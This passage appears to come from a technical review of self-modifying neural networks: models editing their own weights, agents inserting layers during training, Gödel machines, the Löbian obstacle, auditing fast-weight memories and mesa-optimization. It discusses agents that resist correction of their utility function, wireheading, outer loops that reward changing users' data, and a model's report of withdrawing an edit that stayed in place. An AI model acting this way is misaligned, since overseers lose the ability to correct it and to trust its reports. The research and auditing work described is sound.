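| Damaged copy | 0.0% |
| Full repair | 33.0% |
| Change to the damaged matrix only | 55.0% |
| Changes to the other 19 matrices only | 0.5% |

The model found the fault, but its unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. Although the session had used only text, the full repair also raised average accuracy on six image tests from 7.3% to 70.2%. The original model's average was 84.3%.

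The repair reduced the overall size of the values in the damaged rows to about a twentieth, but it did not recover the original values. The rows still contained noise with roughly ten times the normal spread. Noise with 20 times the normal spread had not reduced accuracy in an earlier trial, which explains why limiting the largest values was enough. The test therefore shows that the model can find a conspicuous fault, but leaves open whether it could find a subtle one.

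### The effect of scale

The smaller models did much worse at editing themselves. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and 90% of its code runs failed. The 4-billion-parameter model kept adding changes even though the edited version solved no problems in any of its 17 tests, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show a drop in accuracy.

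Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. But at the token limit that all four sizes shared, the largest model also withdrew its edit to its own weights. Its successful sessions used the shorter limit, which allowed more tests, and the smaller models had no sessions at that limit. The repair task is a fairer comparison because the conditions were nearly the same for every size. Only the largest model succeeded at it, but each size had only one session.

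### An agent inside a training run

doubleAI's agent changes a network before its training is finished. In an experiment with nanochat, a small language model with 12 layers, the agent looked for places where the network needed help. It imagined a new module after each layer and calculated which change to that layer's output would reduce the loss most. doubleAI calls this measure the phantom gradient. According to a Chinese news report, 网易's *AI亲手改写Transformer架构！DeepSeek自我改造暴涨7分* (2026), it pointed to layers 2 and 4.

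The agent then wrote dozens of short programs and ranked them by how well their output matched the desired change on one batch of data. It inserted the best one as a new layer and multiplied the layer's output by a gate that started at zero, so the network's predictions did not change at first. Gradient descent raised the gate to 0.58 within 100 training steps, and the program began to affect the predictions.

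After 1,000 steps, the agent added a layer, written in about 20 lines of code, that compares the network's earlier predictions with the tokens that actually followed. The layer finds the 64 most similar past errors and uses them to take a gradient step on the hidden states. Like DeltaNet, it corrects errors as the network processes text, but an agent wrote this inner learner during training. 网易 reports that three such insertions saved about 15% of a 1,500-step training run. A control with scrambled code did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that the programs' logic mattered.

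In this experiment, the agent's ranking and gradient descent on the gate were both used to lower the training loss. If an agent is allowed to change the data or the objective, that loss no longer reliably measures improvement, because removing difficult examples would lower it without improving the network. An independent evaluation would need problems and scoring code that the agent cannot see or change.

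doubleAI's summary does not establish that any evaluation met this condition. It gives accuracy on CLRS-Text, a collection of classical algorithms. The network had learned some input sizes but failed on the sizes in between, and new layers raised accuracy there from 33% to 79%. doubleAI also writes that such agents can work from a handful of failing examples. If the agent used examples of the in-between sizes, the score would not be an independent test.

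In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the agent and the model being modified, and it raised its accuracy on two 2026 mathematics competitions from 64% to 71%. According to 网易, it changed no weights but wrote code that monitors its seven deepest layers for signs of an error and then goes back to recompute. The summary does not specify whether the model had access to the competition problems when it designed this code. The results that doubleAI highlights all come from added code layers, so they are little evidence of what happens when an agent rewrites its training objective.

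### What a readable edit reveals

A log is more reliable evidence of what a model did than the model's own statement about its edit. Nothing prevented the models in the first series from reading other files, but Fan and colleagues checked all 573 code runs and found that none had opened the original weights, the record of the damage or the test problems. In its first session, the largest model said in its final reply that it was withdrawing its edit and included code to delete it, but the software did not run code in final replies. The ten edited matrices stayed in storage, although Fan and colleagues counted the edit as withdrawn.

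Readable code can also have more than one reasonable description. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. They describe the result as native editing of weights. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW and three co-authors show that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's hidden states in a chosen direction. The layer-8 edit by Fan and colleagues' model has the same form. For an input $h$ to the edited matrix,

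$$(W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W)\,h = Wh - 0.05\,(u^{\top}Wh)\,u$$

so the new output is the old one minus a multiple of the fixed direction $u$. This describes the calculation exactly, but not which answers will change.

In GPT-6 Astra's case, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reports that accuracy on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the goal was better mathematics. The same approach brought no meaningful gain in a model that rarely repeated itself. An edit can therefore affect tasks its author did not have in mind, and the effect depends on the network's existing faults.

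A test of an edit may not predict how the model performs under other conditions. In Fan and colleagues' second series, sessions 1 and 8 both raised the time-step bias and gained 2.5 points in the check, but one gained 0.5 points on new problems and the other gained 6.6. They recommend evaluating every self-edited model for safety as well as for its task, and having a person confirm it before use. Their own tests of the edits to the undamaged model measured only mathematics.

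## Whether stacked learners preserve what they were trained for

When language models edited their own weights, researchers tested the edits on mathematics problems, which can miss changes in anything else the models were trained to do. For stronger assurance, theorists have looked for conditions under which a self-modifying system keeps its objective through any number of changes. Most of their results concern agents that evaluate a change before making it, but self-referential weight matrices and HOPE's memories do not do this.

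### A machine that proves each rewrite useful

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function $u$, which is typically the expected sum of future rewards. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof of this statement, the target theorem:

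$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep the current program})$$

Once it finds such a pair, the program carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current program also means continuing the search, so the right-hand side includes the reward from any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns one unit of reward every ten steps. It considers a rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install, doubles its earnings and deletes the proof searcher. Switching would earn 999,000/5 = 199,800 units, about twice what the machine would earn if it never changed. But if the searcher would find a program after another 100,000 steps that earns a unit every four steps and also takes 1,000 steps to install, waiting would earn 10,000 + 899,000/4 = 234,750 units. The target theorem is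 therefore false for the first rewrite, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove it and does not switch.

The proof must also account for everything the new program would later do to itself. Schmidhuber concludes that this collapses all levels of learning to learn into one. Irie and colleagues make a similar claim for the self-referential weight matrix, but there the levels collapse only because one matrix holds all the weights, and no part of the system evaluates the later effects of a change.

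A Gödel machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. However, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements have no proof in the machine's formal system, so it may have to pass up useful rewrites. It also passes up those whose proofs it cannot find in time.

The machine can also keep its objective while changing its behavior. Schmidhuber expects that it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward.

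### The Löbian obstacle

If the new program keeps a proof searcher, the value of a rewrite depends on what that searcher will later approve. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most direct way to formalize such agents runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle.

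Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system $T$ and acts only after proving in $T$ that the action is good. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument that they will be good. Because the successor will act only on what $T$ proves, the agent has to prove, for every statement $\varphi$ on which the successor might act, that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true.

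Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out such a general proof. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$" and $T \vdash$ for what $T$ can in fact prove. For any system of this kind that is strong enough for arithmetic,

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

In other words, $T$ can prove that its proofs of $\varphi$ are trustworthy only if it can already prove $\varphi$ itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

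1. Suppose $T$ proves that $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$. Add the assumption that $\varphi$ is false. The enlarged system can now prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$.
2. If $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, adding the assumption that $\varphi$ is false causes no contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. Since assuming that $\varphi$ is false leads to a contradiction, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

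If the agent could prove the general statement for every $\varphi$, it could prove it for "zero equals one". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that zero equals one, and an agent that can prove a contradiction can prove that any action is good.

The agent can still trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if $T$ can prove that the weaker system is sound. But each generation can then prove less than the one before. In a series of 100 systems, each able to prove the soundness of only the one below it, an agent that starts at the top reaches the weakest system after 99 rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

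Löb's theorem concerns proofs and does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this difference to sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the simplest case, the agent chooses a complete policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, and its utility depends only on its outward behavior. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is one without it that produces the same behavior and so has the same utility. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later version of itself.

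An agent that chooses each action separately can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It earns \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, so it would gain by modifying itself to press green both times. They rule out such cases by assumption, but concede that their proof relies too heavily on that assumption.

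### Which agents keep their utility function

Even an agent that can predict the effects of a rewrite perfectly may want to change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, considered agents that can replace their own policy or utility function with any action they take. In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it set its utility to the maximum of 1, whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

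- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per move. After the change, the agent would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by its original utility function. Each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant reward of $r$ per move has a total value of $r/(1-0.9) = 10r$. Counting from the first move after the change, the agents arrive at these values:

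| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that these patterns hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, setting its utility to the maximum everywhere is always an optimal choice. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may modify itself, but if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its initial utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version of this result, limited to agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain, a restriction that Everitt and colleagues do not need.

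The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what every modification will do. It also covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to, and it does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, for example by changing the program that reports who won the game.

Stability can also be harmful. If the designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. It may also modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers its expected utility.

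### Do the theorems apply to self-referential networks?

A self-referential weight matrix does not fit any of these types. Neither it nor HOPE's memories predict the consequences of a write or compare them with those of leaving the weights alone.

Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary learning from their definition of self-modification. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action from experience. Its behavior changes as it learns, but a single fixed rule still determines its next action from its entire history. The same is true of a trained self-referential matrix or HOPE model. Its initial weights and update formulas are fixed, so its outputs depend only on the inputs it has received, and under this definition it follows one policy throughout, even if it rewrites all its weights.

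The results for deliberate self-modification are therefore not evidence either way about whether these networks preserve what they were trained for. The networks also lack the hedonistic agent's motive for changing its goal. The error of a HOPE memory would be zero if its keys and values were equal, but its update holds the target fixed and moves the memory's response toward it, rather than trying to make the keys and values equal.

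However, a learner with no motive to change its objective can still change it. A Gödel machine checks every rewrite against its utility function, and a realistic agent checks it against a prediction. The only comparable check in a self-referential matrix is the outer loop, which evaluates writes in advance, but only for sequences like those in training.

The protections from earlier sections are narrower. VisionHOPE's non-expansion theorem applies to every write but limits only the size of the weights. Fitness monotonic execution gives harmful rewrites less computing time, but only after they have lowered the reward. So an unchecked rewrite offers less assurance than one an agent has evaluated, even though the theorems about such agents don't apply.

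### How small losses compound

A toy calculation shows why the number of rewrites matters. Suppose each rewrite has a 99.9% chance of preserving some property of a network, such as a preference it acquired in training, and that the network never recovers the property once it is lost. After $n$ rewrites, the network still has the property with probability $0.999^n$, which is about 90% after 100 rewrites and 37% after 1,000. The 99.9% figure is invented, but a network that writes to its weights at every token does make 1,000 rewrites within a few pages of text.

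Several kinds of protection would keep the chance at about 90%:

| Protection | Chance that the property remains after 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Reset to the initial state every 100 rewrites | 90%, just before the tenth reset |
| A test that rejects nine in ten harmful rewrites | 90% |
| A 1% chance per rewrite of recovering the lost property | 91% |

Self-referential weight matrices reset at the start of each sequence, and VisionHOPE resets for every image, so losses in their fast weights can't build up from one input to the next. A reset helps less if the initial state can also change, because resetting to a state that has lost the property won't restore it. This can happen in the nested variant of HOPE's slower memories while the slower levels keep learning. Suppose the initial state changes once for every 100 fast writes, and each change carries the same 1-in-1,000 risk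 of losing the property. After 100,000 fast writes, the initial state has changed 1,000 times, and the chance that it still has the property is 37%.

The calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk, independent of the others. In a real network, one write may undo the damage of another, or a single bad write may make all later ones worse. Still, Irie and colleagues' results on long sequences show a similar pattern. For their network trained with the five-task loss, accuracy was 42.3 points above chance over five tasks, 32.0 over ten and 17.6 over twenty. The margin shrank by 5.4% per additional task between five and ten tasks, and by 5.8% between ten and twenty. Many curves would fit three figures, and accuracy can fall without any change in objective. But the nearly constant rate suggests that losses can compound once a sequence is longer than those in training.

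### Towers of optimizers that share one loss

Adding levels does not always make a learner less stable. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, stacked optimizers on top of one another, so that each adjusted the settings of the one below. At the bottom, gradient descent changes the network's weights $w$ with a step size $\alpha$. One level up, another optimizer changes $\alpha$ by following the gradient of the same loss $f$:

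$$\alpha_{i+1} = \alpha_i - \kappa\,\frac{\partial f(w_i)}{\partial \alpha_i} = \alpha_i + \kappa\,\nabla f(w_i)\cdot\nabla f(w_{i-1})$$

The step size $\alpha$ grows when two consecutive gradients point the same way, because the last step was probably too short, and shrinks when they point in opposite directions, because the step went too far. For example, if a single weight has an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\kappa$ of 0.001, consecutive gradients of 4 and 2 raise $\alpha$ to 0.108, while gradients of 4 and −2 lower it to 0.092. Another optimizer can adjust $\kappa$ in the same way, and so on up the tower. A person chooses only the starting values and the fixed step size at the top.

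Chandra and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, with one pass through the training data. Gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.01 reached 77.5% accuracy. When a second optimizer adjusted the step size, it rose to 0.145 and accuracy rose to 88.4%. Fixing the step size at 0.145 from the start gave 88.8%, so the tower had found a good setting but took a little time to reach it. A similar tower raised Adam's accuracy from 91.1% to 94.4%.

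Taller towers were less sensitive to a poor starting value. Each additional level let the researchers start with step sizes about ten times smaller, until the benefit leveled off at five or six levels. In the final version of the paper, Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022) also reported reduced sensitivity for convolutional and recurrent networks. But no tower in the 2019 experiments recovered from an initial step size above 100, probably because such large steps make the loss too erratic to follow.

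All the levels of these towers reduce the same external loss. An upper level can set a bad step size, but it has no separate objective to pass down. HOPE's slower memories similarly usually learn to predict the next token, the task on which the outer loop trains the whole model. Its fast memories instead use targets that depend on their own weights. The risk therefore depends more on whether the levels share an external objective than on how many levels there are.

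### Outer loops that reward changing the data

A shared objective may still not be enough if one level optimizes over a longer period than another. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they later receive. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by making their interests more predictable. A learner optimized only for its current prediction has no incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues asked whether adding an outer loop would make it do so, even if the loss or reward stayed the same.

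Their outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became exactly zero at the next step. The learner could therefore lower its loss by making the data easier to predict. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to the error on that number but removes the error on the other, so the total falls to about 1.25.

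The other test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximize only the current reward, so the intended behavior was to defect.

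Without an outer loop, the basic learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. With population-based training and large populations, they often did not. An agent that happened to keep cooperating earned 0 per round, while one that kept defecting earned −0.5, so population-based training copied the cooperator. This happened even though the outer loop included no explicit instruction to value future rewards. Larger populations and more frequent copying made such failures more common.

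Krueger and colleagues identified two causes. First, the outer loop evaluates results over a longer period than the inner learner does. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, agents cooperated only if that algorithm added up rewards over more than one step. Second, an agent's current behavior is correlated with its past behavior, so an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round and therefore receives a higher reward.

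This second cause does not require an outer loop. In three of five runs, an ordinary Q-learning agent that considered only the current reward cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent tended to repeat its actions, it mostly saw rewards of 0 for cooperating twice and −0.5 for defecting twice, which made cooperation look about as good as defection.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step. An agent that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next agent in that copy, so the outer loop no longer favors cooperation. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unintended behavior almost to its level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten agents with copying after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

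The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training with 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to benefit from the incentive. The simulation builds in the ways users change, so it can't show how strong the effect would be in a real service.

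The outer loop of a self-referential weight matrix also optimizes over a longer span than any single write, because it adjusts the initial weights according to errors over a whole sequence. If the training data are a fixed collection of text or images, the network's outputs cannot change its next input, so the incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied is absent. The incentive would be present if a deployed assistant kept training its initial weights on conversations with users, because its answers affect what users write next.

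In HOPE, early writes change the keys, values and targets from which the memories later learn. If the training gradient passes through these writes, the outer loop can reinforce early writes that make later data more useful for predicting text. Designers want this from meta-learning, but it also means that what the whole system will learn can't be determined from the behavior of one level alone.

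### A new problem, or faster drift?

One view is that stacking only speeds up ordinary drift. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that a large enough network with fixed weights can imitate any self-referential one, so self-reference makes no new kind of change in behavior possible. Simpler systems drift too. Q-learning failed the cooperation test without an outer loop, and in Luo and colleagues' experiments, language models trained on their own output with a fixed update rule became much worse at predicting human-written text. On this view, self-referential networks differ mainly in how often they change, and resets and regular tests are the right response.

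The other view is that stacking itself creates a problem. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, learners that behaved as intended without an outer loop stopped doing so when one was added, even though it used the same reward. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence proof covers only what networks can represent, and two networks that can represent the same behavior may learn different things in training. Self-generated targets also remove the external reference that can correct a DeltaNet memory when it drifts.

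Both views are partly right. Stacking can change which behavior training rewards, though it does not create a new kind of behavior. Regular tests will catch this change only if they cover the affected behavior. The evidence for the change comes from small, artificial tests of population-based training, which copies whole sets of weights between learners. HOPE and the self-referential matrix usually use gradient descent as their outer loop, and how strongly the effect would appear there is an open question.

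The experiments on these networks described so far measure accuracy, reward or perplexity. A worse result on any of these could mean that the network has lost a skill, or that it still has the skill but uses it for something else, so the experiments do not settle the question. Hubinger and colleagues' maze example suggests a way to tell the two apart. Researchers could train a self-referential agent to reach red doors, let it modify itself over many unrelated inputs, and then place it in mazes that contain blue doors and other red objects. If it still found its way easily but went to different objects than before, its goal would have changed while its skill remained. Running the same test on an agent with fixed key and value projections would show how much of the change was due to self-reference.

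## Which levels keep a fixed objective, and whether it can be audited

The maze experiment would test an agent's behavior for signs of a changed goal. An auditor who can read the weights could also check what each level's updates move the weights toward and whether that target can change. The table compares the main systems on both points.

| Level | What changes | How often | Formula | Target | Who supplies the target | Does the change outlive the context? |
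|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential matrix of 2022 | The whole matrix | Every input | Delta rule | What the matrix returns at its query | The matrix itself | No |
| HOPE's fast memories | Content, keys, values and rates | Every token, with effect from the next chunk | Delta gradient descent with forgetting | What each memory returns for the value | Each memory itself | No |
| VisionHOPE's memories | Content, keys, values and rates | Every token, with effect from the next row or column | As in HOPE, with two limits on the step | What each memory returns for the value | Each memory itself | No |
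| HOPE's slower memories | Feedforward blocks | Once per chunk | Gradient descent | Usually the next token | Whoever wrote the text | Depends on the variant |
| Consolidation in the sleep framework | New experts | Before each update of a faster block | Distillation | The model's output before that update | The model itself | Yes |
| Outer loop of these networks | Initial states and all other trained weights | Every training batch | Gradient descent | Correct labels or next tokens | The developers, who choose the data | Yes |
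| Fitness monotonic execution | All weights of a candidate | Every step | Delta rule, then selection by reward | What the network returns at its query | The network itself, while people set the reward | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues' weight edits | Almost any weight | Once per session | Code that the model writes | Correct answers within a token limit | People | Yes |

### Three meanings of a fixed objective

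HOPE's fast memories have a fixed objective in the sense that its formula is always the squared error, but their targets change with their weights. In the earlier example with single numbers, the content memory held 0.5, and its target for the input 1 was 1.5. After one write, the content memory holds 0.6 and the value memory 3.6, so the target for the same input becomes 2.16.

If the key has length 1, the squared error for this input also rises, from 1 to 2.4. The write moved the memory toward its old target, but the target moved further away. An auditor who watched only the inner loss would see it get worse and could not tell whether anything had gone wrong.

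In a stricter sense, an objective is fixed only if the target, or the source of the data, stays fixed as well. HOPE's slower memories usually learn to predict the next token, and they cannot change that task, but after release users may supply the text. Suppose a model gives a false word a probability of 0.1 and a user's document keeps repeating it. If the model learns to give the word a probability of 0.9, its loss on that word falls from 2.30 to 0.11, which counts as an improvement under the fixed loss. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) warns that people could steer a quickly updating model toward false or harmful beliefs in this way. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a model could unlearn its safety training by accident.

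The third meaning is a fixed evaluation from outside the learner. The outer loop provides one during training by measuring the whole model's errors. Behrouz and colleagues treat pretraining as one more level, with its own data, objective and optimizer, which designers can stop or continue, and they conclude that there is no clear border between training and use. But whether this level is still running matters a great deal for an audit, because once it stops, nothing compares new writes with the training objective, although the initial states still reflect it. Fitness monotonic execution, by contrast, keeps scoring candidates by their reward for as long as it runs.

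Once outer training has stopped in a released HOPE model, the formula for the fast memories is therefore fixed, but their target can still change. The slower memories keep the same loss function, although the data it is applied to can change. No outside evaluation corrects either kind of memory.

### Does a readable loss reveal what a model pursues?

The main objection to auditing objectives in this way is that a trained model may be a mesa-optimizer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a mesa-optimizer's objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data.

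The best-known experimental evidence that training can produce such an inner objective comes from von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to predict the next observation $s_{t+1}$ in artificial sequences. In the simplest case, each observation was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise, and every sequence had a new matrix. The network could not memorize the matrices, so it had to infer each one from the sequence. The researchers suspected that it did so by reducing this loss inside its layers:

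$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's internal estimate of the matrix. It exists only in the activations, and the weights stay fixed. A network with a single layer of linear attention matched one step of gradient descent on this loss almost exactly. For networks with six such layers, the team found a formula that used 16 parameters per attention head instead of the original 3,200 and was almost as accurate. Even this formula was hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm, so the team turned to probes, simple decoders that estimate a quantity from a layer's activations. The probes predicted the next observation more accurately from later layers, as expected if each layer improved the estimate.

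The learned objective did not suit every task. In another test, the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3, y_3$ alternated between the inputs and answers of a regression problem. The network still paired every item with the next one, as it had in training, so it learned from three correct pairs and two false ones ($y_1$ with $x_2$ and $y_2$ with $x_3$). Its error rose briefly before it fell, and it learned less well than it could have. This is a harmless case of the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues described.

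Theoretical results are similar. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under a condition on how sequences begin, training turns a one-layer linear transformer into a network that takes one such gradient step. The trained network recovers the data's true pattern only under a stronger condition, so it can be an optimizer and still reach the wrong answer.

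These experiments and proofs concern small networks and artificial data. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on predicting symbols from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose symbols depend on a hidden state. With enough context, the models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones, but no single known algorithm matched the models' predictions in all 75 versions of the task. The researchers also found that early layers contained information about candidate algorithms that later layers did not use. So an auditor who finds an objective in a network's activations with a probe also has to alter that information and check whether the predictions change.

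People may learn little about what a network does from its inner loss, even when they wrote that loss themselves. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, studied networks that update fast weights to map keys to values. Taking more inner gradient steps lowered the inner loss but made the networks worse at their tasks. They then trained new models with the sign of every inner update reversed, so that each update raised the inner loss. The language model's perplexity was 16.19, compared with 16.43 for the normal version (lower is better), and an image classifier's accuracy was 79.6%, compared with 79.3%.

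This is possible because training can adjust the slow weights to compensate. If the inner rule subtracts $v k^{\top}$ instead of adding it, training can make the slow weights produce $-v$, and the two changes cancel. Someone who read only the inner losses would have expected one model to store its values and the other to avoid them. Liu and colleagues did not test HOPE, whose values come from changing memories, so it is unclear whether HOPE could compensate in the same way.

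### What a fixed target rules out

The objection shows that a readable loss is not enough, but such a loss can still narrow what an auditor has to check. The clearest example is a layer that fully minimizes its written loss at every token. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models of up to 1 billion parameters from such layers. Each layer finds the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

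$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'\le t} \zeta_{tt'}\,\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^{\top})$$

where $\zeta_{tt'}$ gives older tokens less weight and the last term penalizes large entries. For example, suppose the values 2 and 4 arrive at the key 1, with no forgetting and a penalty of 1. The solution is $(2+4)/(2+1) = 2$. An auditor who has the keys and values can recompute this number and confirm that the layer did what its formula requires.

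The auditor still has to examine the frozen part of the network, which produces the keys, values and queries. It may encode an unwanted objective, but it computes the same mapping for every text, so the auditor can examine that mapping with one set of tests. In a self-referential network, the mapping changes as the network runs, so the auditor would have to examine it again in every new state. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also acknowledge that learned learning algorithms are harder to interpret and to monitor for biases.

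MesaNet has a readable objective and still had lower perplexity than DeltaNet and a transformer built on the same base architecture. However, it needed more computation than DeltaNet and was worse than transformers at recalling details from the context.

### Recording the changes

Auditing a self-modifying network requires a record of its states, because the code and initial weights do not show what its weights have become. For a small network, this record takes little storage. The network that Irie and colleagues trained on Omniglot has two self-referential layers with 16 heads each, and each head is a matrix with 52 rows and 16 columns. The network therefore has 26,624 changing weights, which take up 106 kilobytes at four bytes each. Saving them after every input in a sequence of 1,000 inputs would take 106 megabytes.

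A log of the writes would be smaller. Each head's write depends only on its current matrix and 36 numbers: 16 for the key, 16 for the query and four learning rates. Logging these numbers for the whole sequence takes 4.6 megabytes. These numbers and the initial matrix are enough to recompute every later state and self-generated target.

Large slow memories take more storage to record. A HOPE model with 1.3 billion parameters takes up 2.6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving a full copy every 2,048 tokens would take about 1.3 terabytes per million tokens, though an auditor could save space by storing only the blocks that changed.

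The record shows when a learning rate or target changed suddenly and by how much, but not what the change means. Irie and colleagues recorded the learning rates of their game-playing agents but found it hard to interpret anything beyond the range of values. A detailed record could also reveal private information from a user's text.

Comparing a saved state with the trained initial state can make the record more informative. The distance between the two is a poor measure, since the most harmful updates in Luo and colleagues' experiments moved the weights least. A better method is to give both states the same inputs, with writing switched off, and compare the keys, rates and targets they produce. This comparison shows whether the network would now learn differently from the same data, but only for the inputs tested. It needs one additional run per saved state. It can't distinguish harmful changes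 from useful ones, because a self-referential network is supposed to change how it learns.

In *VisionHOPE*, an auditor can also check whether a recorded state is possible. No memory can be larger than its initial state, and the five memories of each set must keep at least 34 linear relations among their rows. A state that breaks these rules by more than rounding error points to a software fault or a manipulated record. These checks take almost no computation, but they can't rule out a bad objective.

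### Replaying, resetting and freezing

If a network's behavior changed during a sequence, an auditor can find where by replaying the sequence from a saved state. The auditor tests the state halfway through, then repeats this on the half where the change occurred. Ten tests are enough to find one write among 1,000, provided the behavior does not change back. The auditor can then remove the suspicious input and replay the rest to check whether that input was necessary for the change. The method gives no information about inputs that never occurred. It requires storing the original inputs, and the software has to reproduce the original arithmetic closely, because small rounding differences may grow when a network's outputs determine its next updates.

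Resetting the fast memories shows whether a behavior depends on what they learned from the current context. If the behavior remains, the initial state or a slower level can produce it. The same input can cause the same change again after a reset, and the reset also erases useful learning. In Irie and colleagues' games, resets every 50 steps lowered even the score on the training levels, from 34.6 to 28.5.

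Freezing is more selective, because the auditor could hold the memory that produces the keys at its initial state during a replay and let the others change. If the unwanted behavior disappears, it may have depended on changes to that memory, or freezing the memory may have disrupted a network that was trained with all of them changing. If two memories can each cause the behavior, freezing only one of them won't remove it. Each combination of frozen memories requires another replay, and five memories allow 31 combinations.

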